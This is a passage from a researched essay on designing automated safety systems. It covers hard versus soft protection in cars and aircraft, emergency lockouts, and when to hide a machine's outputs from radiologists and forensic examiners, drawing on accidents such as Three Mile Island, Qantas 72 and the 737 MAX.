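Unsafe lane changes are so rare that about five out of six interventions are mistaken, even though the computer judges the traffic correctly 95% of the time.

Hard protection prevents 27 more accidents than soft protection but blocks 470 more proper lane changes. It is therefore worth having only if an accident is more than about 17 times as bad as a blocked lane change (470 / 27). This condition is easily met in ordinary traffic, since a driver who misses a gap usually just waits for another, while a collision at motorway speed can kill her.

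The threshold depends heavily on how often drivers make the mistake, and also on how well they respond to resistance. If only one lane change in 1,000 is unsafe, an accident has to be more than about 175 times as bad as a blocked manoeuvre to justify hard protection. Separately, if drivers give up 95% of unsafe lane changes when the wheel stiffens, soft protection does nearly as well as hard protection, and the threshold rises from 17 to about 104.

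But assuming that drivers always overcome mistaken resistance favors soft protection. A driver who can't see into her blind spot may not know whether the resistance is correct. If she gives up 70% of the time whether it is or not, soft protection also prevents about 329 proper lane changes, only 141 fewer than hard protection. The threshold then falls to about 5. So the case for soft protection depends largely on whether the person can tell a correct intervention from a mistaken one.

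### When the blocked manoeuvre is an escape

A driver may change lanes because a lorry has stopped in front of her. If the computer wrongly blocks that manoeuvre, the result is another accident rather than a short delay.

In the worked example, hard protection prevents 27 more accidents than soft protection but blocks 470 proper lane changes. If more than about 6% of those 470 were escapes, and blocking each one caused an equally bad accident, hard protection would cause more accidents than it prevented. In normal driving, escapes are probably much rarer than that. But computers may misjudge emergencies more often than ordinary traffic, because emergencies are unusual. If the computer wrongly classified half of all escapes as dangerous, hard protection would do net harm once escapes made up more than about 0.6% of proper lane changes.

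Soft protection also hinders the driver in an emergency, because they have to notice the resistance and push harder as they approach the lorry. A designer could try to make the system detect an obstacle ahead and drop its resistance, but that detection could also be wrong.

The model also leaves out manoeuvres that are dangerous but better than the alternative. Suppose a faster car really is coming up in the next lane, but the driver would rather risk a glancing collision with it than hit the lorry head-on. If the computer correctly classifies the lane as unsafe and blocks the lane change, the model counts an accident prevented, even if the driver then dies in a worse one. A designer who uses the model has to count these cases separately.

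### What drivers accept

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested ten students in a driving simulator while distracting them with mental arithmetic. In one scenario, a lane closure made them move over while a faster car was in their blind spot. They crashed in 13 of 20 trials without help, in 1 of 20 with a spoken warning, and in 3 of 20 when the system blocked their steering. They rated both interventions as about equally effective, but found the blocked steering less acceptable (p = 0.018).

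In another scenario, a car cut in front of the drivers and slowed sharply. They crashed in 7 of 20 trials without help, in 2 with a warning, and in none with automatic braking. This time the experiment found no difference in how acceptable they considered the warning and the automatic braking.

Inagaki and Sheridan take results of this kind to mean that people may accept a machine that acts when they have failed to, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. This is plausible, but the 2006 experiment had only ten participants and compared each intervention with a warning, not with the other intervention. Blocking the steering also prevented slightly fewer collisions than the warning did, contrary to the model's prediction, although with so few trials this could be chance.

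Drivers may also have disliked being surprised more than being overruled. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, found that participants accepted interventions started by the system as long as the automation could not surprise them. If surprise is the problem, explaining hard protection may make it more acceptable. In a later simulator experiment of all three designs, drivers accepted hard protection as readily as soft protection. Hard protection also prevented more collisions than the other two designs, which performed about equally well.

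According to Inagaki and Sheridan, the computer in their earlier acceptance experiments never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Real drivers would also experience mistaken interventions, and might become less tolerant of a system that was wrong five times out of six.

Drivers may misunderstand soft protection. Itoh reports an experiment with four traffic situations, in which drivers crashed in 18 of 40 trials without help, in 4 with a warning and in 2 with a slightly stiffer wheel. Stiffness in the wheel signals that something is wrong but doesn't identify the danger. One driver who crashed despite the stiff wheel seems to have thought that it was warning about a vehicle visible in the mirror, when the danger was another vehicle in the blind spot. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) likewise concluded in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* that drivers' mistaken reasoning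 can make soft protection less effective.

Warnings can also change how people drive. In experiments Itoh describes, drivers who got early collision alarms seemed to start waiting for the alarm instead of braking when the road looked dangerous. When the alarm then failed, some braked significantly later. Timing the alarm to when each driver would normally brake appeared to avoid this change, but it prevented fewer collisions than the early alarm when the car ahead slowed most sharply. Drivers hit that car in 10 of 200 trials without an alarm, in 3 with the personalised alarm and in none with the early one.

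### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft designers face a similar choice over the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which an aircraft can fly safely. On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot moves a sidestick and computers determine how far the control surfaces move. In normal operation, however far the pilot moves the sidestick, the computers keep the wing below the angle at which it would stall, stop the aircraft from banking more than 67 degrees, and limit the load on it to 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g).

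Boeing chose soft protection for the 777. If the aircraft banks more than about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can use more force and keep turning.

With the Airbus design, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without having to feel for the point at which the wing will stall. Boeing's design lets pilots go past a limit, which they may need to do to save the aircraft. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine and dived about 32,000 feet near San Francisco. The crew pulled out at around 9,500 feet, with forces of about 5 g that tore off parts of the tail, and landed safely. With a limit of 2.5 g, the aircraft would have needed more height to recover, but it still had around 9,500 feet left, so a gentler recovery might also have worked. Envelope protection might even have prevented the dive.

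The model helps to distinguish the limit on the wing's angle from the limit on load. Once the wing reaches its stalling angle, pulling harder reduces lift, so hard protection against a stall blocks very few useful manoeuvres. Designers build in a margin above the load limit. An airliner must withstand 2.5 g without permanent damage and 3.75 g without breaking, so a pilot might reasonably accept damage to the aircraft to avoid hitting a mountain. An aircraft could therefore have a hard limit on the wing's angle and a soft one on load.

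Hard protection is also easier to justify here than for lane changes because the computers measure the aircraft's angle and load directly and do not have to infer the pilot's intent. False data can still trigger a protection when the aircraft is flying normally, as happened on a Qantas Airbus in 2008. A crew can remove the protections by switching off some of the computers, but may not have time to do so.

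Accident records do not settle the dispute, because both companies' modern airliners crash very rarely and differ in too many other ways to attribute a difference in accident rates to this choice.

### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers use a temporary lockout. Under IEEE 603, an engineering standard that US regulations adopt, a protective action in a reactor must continue to completion once it has started. Afterwards, an operator can return the system to normal only by a separate, deliberate act.

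The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the best-known argument for such rules. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from one of the plant's reactors. Emergency pumps started automatically and replaced some of the water. But a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators believed that it had closed. A gauge also showed the water level rising in the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, so the operators concluded that there was too much water. They turned off one pump and greatly reduced the flow from another. The core overheated and about half of it melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling running.

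This was a case of acting wrongly. Unneeded cooling water might have damaged equipment and kept the plant shut for a while, but too little water destroyed the reactor. There are also probably few situations in which cutting off emergency cooling within minutes is the only way to avert a disaster, so in the model's terms, few of the blocked manoeuvres would be escapes.

The operators had enough time, since the valve stayed open for more than two hours before anyone closed a backup valve behind it. A lockout would have helped because their instruments had misled them, and more time alone did not correct the error. But a lockout covering the whole plant could also have prevented the vital step of closing the backup valve, so this is a case for a lockout that protects only the pumps.

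A completion rule does not necessarily achieve this, because completing the start-up sequence is not the same as running until the core is safe. A version of the rule existed before 1979, and the pumps did start as intended. After the accident, US regulators told operators of similar reactors to keep the emergency pumps on until the plant met stated conditions. One set required the pumps to have run for 20 minutes and the coolant to be at least 50°F below its boiling point. This was an instruction rather than a physical barrier, but it had operators check measurements instead of relying on their general impression of the plant.

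The lockout needs an end point like this because too much cooling can also be dangerous. If nobody could ever stop the pump, cold water at high pressure could crack an ageing reactor vessel.

### Avoiding the ground in fighter aircraft

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Warnings help only some of them. In 38% of such accidents involving commercial jets from 1987 to 1996, the warning came late or the pilot responded improperly.

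In 2014, the US Air Force began using an automatic ground collision avoidance system in its F-16 fighters. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to avoid the ground and the pilot does not respond, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control when the danger has passed. The pilot can override the system.

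The designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding collisions third. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that intervened early would get in their way. Waiting until the last moment keeps false interventions rare, because by then a pilot who was going to pull up would normally have done so.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and eleven pilots. In 2016, for example, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive until the system pulled it out. He would probably have crashed without it. To compare the system with a firmer or softer one, a designer would also need to know how often it intervened unnecessarily, which the count of saves does not show.

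Allowing an override adds little risk when the pilot is unconscious, because he can't use it. In the model's terms, y is 1, and soft protection prevents as many accidents as hard protection. A disoriented pilot is a harder case because he may think he is flying level and fight the recovery. The Air Force accepts that risk so that a pilot who knows better than the system can keep control. This choice is easier to defend for trained fighter pilots than for ordinary drivers, who, as Inagaki points out, usually get no training after their driving test.

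### When time pressure favours a lockout

A warning works only if the person has time to notice it, understand it and act. When two airliners are on a collision course, the standard warning system advises the pilots to climb or descend. This advice comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and pilots are expected to respond within five seconds. A car's collision warning gives the driver a few seconds at most. A designer could therefore sensibly rely on a warning in the airliner and automatic braking in the car.

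Inagaki and Sheridan point out another disadvantage of warnings. A computer can reduce its false alarms by waiting to see how the situation develops, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's reaction time, so the computer can wait longer and make fewer mistakes.

These reasons support letting the machine act, but they don't by themselves justify stopping a person from overriding it. The argument for a lockout is that a person may have time to override the machine but too little time to judge whether it is wrong. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, considers it unrealistic to expect a driver to evaluate emergency braking, decide that it is wrong and correct it within a few seconds. An override would therefore rarely help the driver, and if startled, she might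 use it by reflex and cancel a correct intervention.

Time pressure also raises the standard that the machine has to meet, because if the operator can't correct it in the few seconds available, nobody else can. A car that brakes hard for a shadow on a busy motorway may cause a crash before the driver understands why. Designers should favour a lockout under time pressure only if the person's quick reactions are likely to be worse than the machine's mistakes. They can test this in a simulator by including false interventions as well as correct ones.

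When there is more time, designers can combine the options. Inagaki describes a system that first helps the driver see what is happening, then warns her if her behaviour does not fit the traffic, and takes control only if she does not respond or little time is left. Most drivers would then rarely reach the last stage. But each stage needs its own threshold, and warnings that come too early may teach people to wait for them.

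### Handing control over and back

A permanent lockout rules out the hand-overs that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, at least for the part of the task it covers. A brief lockout is compatible with them. Automatic braking, for example, takes control from the driver and then gives it back. Whether a lockout conflicts with the recommendation also depends on who decides when it starts.

If the person decides, she has to realise that she needs help. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse's remark that people are likely to have the least attention to spare for an aid when they need it most. If the machine decides, it can help someone who is distracted or unconscious, but that person is not in charge during the intervention.

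Brief emergency lockouts have little effect on people's skills. A driver whose car brakes for her once a year still does the rest of the braking herself. A lockout that covers all routine work erodes skills more, so an organisation that wants people to stay in practice has to give them some of that work when a mistake is unlikely to do serious harm.

It is harder for a machine to hand control back to a person than to take it. Inagaki lists the principles of a Japanese government project on safer vehicles. Under them, drivers should be able to override an assistance system, and control should pass smoothly to the driver when a situation exceeds the system's range. Hard protection violates the first principle by design. The second is difficult to meet because of the problem Bainbridge described, in which the machine returns control after a long lockout to an unpractised person in exactly the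 situations it can't handle.

This happened to the crew of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the Airbus's airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computers dropped their protection against a stall. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments. One of them kept raising the nose, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

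A designer can reduce this danger by making an emergency lockout end in a condition that needs no immediate skill, such as a stopped car or an aircraft climbing away from the ground. Even then, someone has to be able to take over. The F-16's system returns control when it no longer detects threatening terrain, but if the pilot is still unconscious, the aircraft may start to descend again and the system must repeat the recovery. Protections that switch themselves off when their data fail need a different remedy, because the computer may be unable to bring the aircraft to a safe condition. Pilots have to practise flying without these protections and know immediately when they have switched off.

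## Deciding what people may see

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 needed to know at once that their aircraft had lost its stall protection. In other jobs, people may work better if they see less of what the machine is doing. For example, a radiologist who hasn't seen the software's result for a scan has to study the scan herself.

A designer can hide four things: a single output, such as the software's result for one scan; the machine's confidence in that output; the machine's current mode or action, such as whether an autopilot is holding altitude or descending; and the fact that the machine exists. A good reason for hiding one is rarely a good reason for hiding the others.

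### Why separate judgements are worth more

Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers, and a clinic calls a patient back if either of them sees something suspicious. Of 1,000 cancers, the first radiologist misses 100. If the second judges independently, she misses 10% of those 100, so together they miss 10. If she copies the first, they miss all 100. If she copies on half of the scans and judges the rest independently, they miss 55. The arithmetic is the same if a machine replaces one of the radiologists.

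Hiding an output stops people from copying it, but it can't make two judgements fully independent. Two readers of the same scan may both miss a tumour because dense tissue obscures it, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Independence also leads to more false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, two independent readers together flag nearly 10%, and somebody has to resolve the extra cases.

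People follow machines even in work they know well. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. All of the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

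The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Experience seems to protect people more on some tasks than on others, so a hospital might have more reason to hide outputs from trainees than from senior staff.

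### Showing the answer before or after

A designer who wants people to use the software can still delay its answer until they have recorded their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional answer first, then saw the assessment and could revise their answer.

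When the software flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The researchers also analyzed the findings on which they expected experts to agree, where the right answer is clearest. On these, radiologists who saw the software's assessment from the start were more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Given those differences, showing the assessment at once would be better if the software is right more than two-thirds of the time, and across all findings this software was right 94% of the time. But the study was too small to measure such differences reliably.

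The radiologists who answered first hardly used the software, although it was more accurate than they were. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the software had disagreed, so their final answers were almost the same as if they had worked alone. Answering first did not measurably slow them down.

An automated answer shown after people have made their own judgement can also reassure them without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists saw the AI's output after a first reading. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

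Asking people to answer before they see the machine's answer preserves an independent judgement, but they may be bad at combining the two. The method is most useful when someone else, or a fixed rule, combines them.

### Withheld context in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories face the same problem with information that comes from people. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had begun to see features in the unclear print from Madrid because they had already seen them in Mayfield's.

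*Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, 2006) reports an experiment with five experienced examiners. The researchers gave them pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had declared a match years earlier, but told them that these were the prints from the Mayfield error. Four of the five changed their conclusion. Five people are too few to estimate how common such changes are, but those four contradicted their own earlier judgements of the same prints.

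In 2015, Dror and other researchers proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before she sees the suspect's print. She may then revise her notes within limits, but the original record stays on file for others to check. The laboratory also keeps facts such as a suspect's confession from her, because they have no bearing on whether the prints match. It may still tell her what surface the print came from, because the surface can explain a distortion.

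Police databases list the stored fingerprints most similar to the one from a crime scene. Dror and colleagues (2012) rearranged these lists during the ordinary casework of 23 examiners. The position of the true match affected how often examiners missed it, and they made more false matches near the top of the list. A laboratory could hide the software's ranking by showing examiners the same candidates in random order.

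### Software as an independent reader in breast screening

In Swedish and British breast screening, two readers normally assess each mammogram separately, and disputed cases are settled by discussion. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, added software as a third reader for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The two radiologists saw neither each other's assessment nor the software's. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it, now with access to the software's results, and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

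Because two radiologists and the software all read the scans, the researchers could work out what each combination would have found. The two radiologists found 250 cancers, while one radiologist and the software found 261. Pairing a radiologist with the software flagged 21% more scans than using two radiologists, but led to 4% fewer recalls after the discussions. If only the software had done the first reading, the hospital would have found 246 cancers and recalled 47% fewer women. Radiologists would still have discussed every scan the software flagged.

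The discussions restored some of the influence that the first stage had removed. Radiologists knew when two colleagues had cleared a scan that only the software had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss the flag, which would make the software look worse than it is.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could check such dismissals because they had more than three years of follow-up records. They took past screenings of 45,602 British women and replaced the second reader's verdict with the software's. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases that needed a further decision. Before arbitration, the first reader and the software had together flagged 34% of the women whose cancers were found at the next screening, compared with 13% for two human readers. Arbitration reduced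 these figures to 8% and 5.5%. In total, the arbitrators overruled the software's correct recall of 93 women who had cancer at the time or were diagnosed later.

This does not mean the arbitrators should have deferred to the software. They also cut mistaken recalls from about 12% to 3% of the women without cancer. Of the 93 overruled cases, 84 had a recorded tumour location. In 36 of these, the software had not marked the tumour correctly, so an arbitrator who checked the area the software marked could reasonably have found nothing.

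A hospital could try hiding the human verdicts from the arbitrators until they have examined the area that the software marked. The British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, instead hid the software's results from all the usual readers and arbitrators. If they decided against recalling a woman whom the software had flagged for recall, a separate panel of senior readers examined the regions it had marked, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer.

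Screening can also work well when radiologists see the software's output. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading. HealthDay (2026) reported that 1.55 women per 1,000 developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 with ordinary reading. MASAI and the Stockholm study used different software and procedures, so comparing them can't show whether MASAI would have found more cancers with the marks hidden.

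### Whether to hide the machine's confidence

Hiding the machine's confidence from someone who can see its answer is harder to justify, because knowing the confidence helps them decide when to rely on the answer. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment, suggested showing the probability of each output as a safeguard against automation bias.

How software presents its confidence also matters. The veterinary software displayed a percentage for each finding and added a red triangle if it was 60 or more. Radiologists who saw this from the start identified 20% of the findings scored 55–59% and 48% of those scored 60–65%. For those who answered first, the difference was smaller, at 25% and 40%. The triangle seems to have influenced people more than a few extra percentage points should, so a designer might show only the percentage.

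Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran the most systematic test in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They paid members of the American public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI model GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were in fact true.

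Let x be the probability shown, and V(x) the chance that a person who sees it judges the statement correctly. If the software decides alone, it picks the more likely answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). To get the most correct answers, the designer should give the statement to a person only if V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x). In the first stage of the experiment, V(x) was higher when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. At x = 0.5, for example, people were right 62% of the time, while the software would have been right 50% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have been right more often if they had followed the software. The researchers attribute most of this loss to people's overconfidence in their own information.

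In the second stage, the researchers tested several designs on new participants. The table shows the share of statements that each design classified correctly.

| Who decides | Probability shown to people | Probability hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every statement | 72.3% | 68.9% |
| Software decides when confident, people decide the rest | 74.9% | 74.7% |

Software alone would have scored 73.3%. When people had to decide every case, hiding the software's prediction lowered their score by more than three percentage points. Once the software decided the cases it was confident about, hiding its predictions on the rest made no significant difference, because those predictions were too uncertain to help people much.

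Disclosure worked because V is convex, so people gained more from confident predictions than they lost from uncertain ones. From the first-stage data, the researchers predicted that people would get 67% of statements right if told only that 65% of all statements were true. If each statement came with a probability of 24%, 57% or 81%, the predicted scores were 73%, 64% and 79%, or about 73% on average. In the second stage, people scored 72.5% with this three-level signal, which was as good as with the exact probabilities. A designer can therefore hide the exact figure without lowering accuracy much, as long as people can tell a confident prediction from an uncertain one.

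Seeing the predictions made people try less hard. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the prediction was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. But the reduced effort did little harm to their judgement overall, and the benefit of the information outweighed that harm.

These results depend on the probabilities being calibrated. If predictions given a 90% probability are right only 70% of the time, showing the figure could do harm. The results also depend on people and software having different information, as they largely did in this experiment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models cases where their information partly overlaps and the person doesn't allow for it. For example, a doctor and a program may both rely on the same earlier report, so the doctor counts it twice. In the model, it can be best to withhold a weak AI's output from the doctor,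 but a sufficiently capable AI helps despite the double counting.

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the accuracy possible with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access. The model alone would get 86.4% of statements right. If people saw its predictions and made every decision themselves, they would get 83.0% right. The best division of cases between people and the model would get 86.7% right, with people deciding roughly one statement in seven. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. If so, as the software improves, what people see becomes less important and which cases they decide becomes more important.

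### When a person and a machine control the same process

The case against concealment is strongest where people and machines jointly control something that keeps changing. Donald Norman (1990), in *The ‘Problem’ with Automation*, blamed inadequate feedback for difficulties that others had attributed to too much automation. In one of his examples, a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco lost engine power and began to pull to one side. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew to how much it was correcting. After the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and dived. Norman pointed out that a human co-pilot who had to hold the controls further and further over would probably have mentioned it.

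*Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes operators who could not tell what their automation was doing, why it was doing it or what it would do next. Such surprises often involve modes, because the same input can have different effects in different modes. In 1992, an Air Inter Airbus hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought the crew had probably confused two descent modes. Entering 33 set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees in one mode, or roughly 800 feet a minute at that speed, and a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute in the other. Airbus later changed the display to make the two settings easier to tell apart.

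Software that reads a mammogram doesn't change it, so the radiologist can judge the image without knowing the software's answer, and the hospital can compare the two later. But an aircraft's movement depends on both the pilot and the autopilot. Suppose keeping the wings level takes ten units of correction and the autopilot supplies nine. The aircraft seems almost normal to the pilot until the autopilot disconnects and she suddenly has to supply all ten. By then it may be too late to tell her what the autopilot was doing.

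The same person may need to see some automated outputs but not others. A hospital could reasonably hide a program's diagnosis from a doctor until she has recorded her own. But it should show her the dose that an automatic pump is giving the patient, because the dose affects the symptoms she is trying to interpret.

People who share control with a machine don't need to see everything, and a display of every small correction could hide the important ones. Anti-lock brakes don't display each adjustment, but the driver can feel the pedal shudder, and a light comes on if the system fails. An operator mainly needs to know which mode the machine is in, whether it is working unusually hard, and whether it is approaching a limit.

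### Hiding that the machine exists

An organisation can hide a machine's outputs from its staff without hiding the machine itself. In the Stockholm study, the radiologists attended a workshop on the software's scores and markings, even though they could not see them during the first reading. People who don't know a system exists can't report its faults or use an override, as the 737 MAX showed, and they may stop trusting the organisation when they find out. The best argument for hiding a machine's existence is that people may become less careful if they know it is checking their work. An organisation that worries about this can measure its staff's performance before and after it introduces the machine.

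The table below suggests what to hide in each situation.

| What to hide | From whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's answer and confidence, when someone else will combine the judgements | First readers | They have recorded their own answers |
| The first readers' verdicts | Arbitrators | They have examined what the machine marked |
| The suspect's print | Forensic examiner | She has recorded the features of the print from the scene |
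| Facts with no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession | Forensic examiner | She has reported her conclusion |
| The software's ranking of possible matches | Forensic examiner | She has compared all the candidates |
| An output that no remaining decision depends on | Operator, if seeing it would distract her | Someone has to explain or correct the result |
| Calibrated confidence, when a person decides with the machine's help | Nobody | Never hide it |
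| The machine's mode, unusual effort and approaching limits in a shared process | Nobody who shares control | Never hide them |
| The machine's existence | Nobody who works with it | Never hide it |

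## What goes wrong when the machine is not reliable enough

Designers who lock or hide an automated function expect it to be right nearly every time. Several aircraft accidents and two benefits scandals show how that expectation can prove wrong. The causes included false sensor data and rules that did not fit the situation. People's power to intervene also varied. Some crews could have overridden the machine but did not know how or ran out of time.

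### False data that the machine accepts

Software can process data correctly and still do the wrong thing if the data are false. A person may notice that a reading conflicts with what she sees and feels, but software checks for such conflicts only if someone has programmed it to.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board. It had three units that measured its speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). One unit began sending bursts of wrong values marked as valid, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. The unit had probably attached the label for one measurement to the number for another.

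The flight computers compared the three units to guard against such errors. They normally averaged the angles from units 1 and 2. If either differed sharply from the other readings, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single burst of wrong readings, but a second burst 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. When that happened, the computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The nose dropped again less than three minutes later, though less sharply.

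The autopilot had disconnected two minutes before the first drop, so the captain was already flying by hand. But the aircraft had Airbus's hard protection, so he couldn't cancel the computers' command by pulling harder. He reported that pulling back had no effect at first, and that the aircraft then responded. The crew could have switched off the faulty unit, or enough of the computers to remove the protection, if they had known what was coming, but they were dealing with a stream of mostly false warnings. An override button would probably not have prevented the injuries, because nobody can be expected to diagnose a fault and cancel a command in under two seconds.

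The same unit had already failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006, without upsetting the flight. Restarting the unit cleared the fault, so maintenance staff would have had little to find. A separate ATSB (2011) notice records that Airbus later redesigned the software so that wrong data from any one unit can't affect how it processes the angle of attack.

This machine may have been reliable enough to use. The flaw had caused one such accident in more than 28 million flight hours, within the limit that the certification rules set for a failure of this severity. Peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment had all missed the flaw.

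The Boeing 737 MAX was much more vulnerable to false data because its MCAS software used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. A misaligned sensor had given readings that were too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

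MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by means of an electric motor. The pilots had three ways to oppose it:

- Pulling back on the control column raised the nose but did not stop the motor. On earlier 737s, pulling back would have stopped it.
- Pressing the trim switches on the column interrupted MCAS and could undo what it had done. But MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.
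- Two cutout switches disconnected the motor, which stopped MCAS completely. The pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

Bellamy (2019) likewise reports that pilots could counter MCAS with the trim or the cutout switches. A Lion Air crew had done so in the same aircraft on its previous flight. According to the Indonesian investigators' findings, reproduced by AirInsight, this crew noticed the stabiliser moving by itself, used the cutout switches, and continued the flight with the manual trim wheel. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel. They reconnected the trim motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The override therefore worked only if the crew used it early enough.

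According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing also calculated that a combination of sensor failures was too unlikely to matter, although one bad sensor was enough to trigger MCAS.

The clearest early sign was the previous Lion Air flight. Its crew did not record in the aircraft's log that the stall warning had stayed on or that they had used the emergency checklist, according to the Indonesian report as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. Their override saved the flight, but the next crew took over an aircraft with the same fault and no record of how to deal with it. After the first crash, a far stronger warning, Boeing and US regulators reminded pilots of the cutout procedure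 but left MCAS dependent on one sensor. The second crash followed less than five months after the first.

The redesigned MCAS, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors the aircraft had always carried and stays off if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never further than a pilot can counter by pulling back.

### Correct rules in a situation nobody planned for

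A machine can also receive accurate data, follow its rules exactly and still do the wrong thing if the rules don't fit the situation. Testing may not reveal this kind of error, since testers tend to check that the software does what the designers intended.

A landing aircraft slows with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Using spoilers or reverse thrust in the air can be disastrous. In 1991, a thrust reverser opened by itself on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. Designers therefore have good reason to lock these devices until the aircraft is on the ground, but the computer needs a way to detect that the aircraft has landed.

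On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, the test was mechanical. The official Polish report on the Warsaw accident, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) has transcribed, gives the conditions:

| Device | What had to happen before it would work |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear |
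| Wheel brakes (normal mode) | Wheels on both sides turning fast enough, by a separate calculation |

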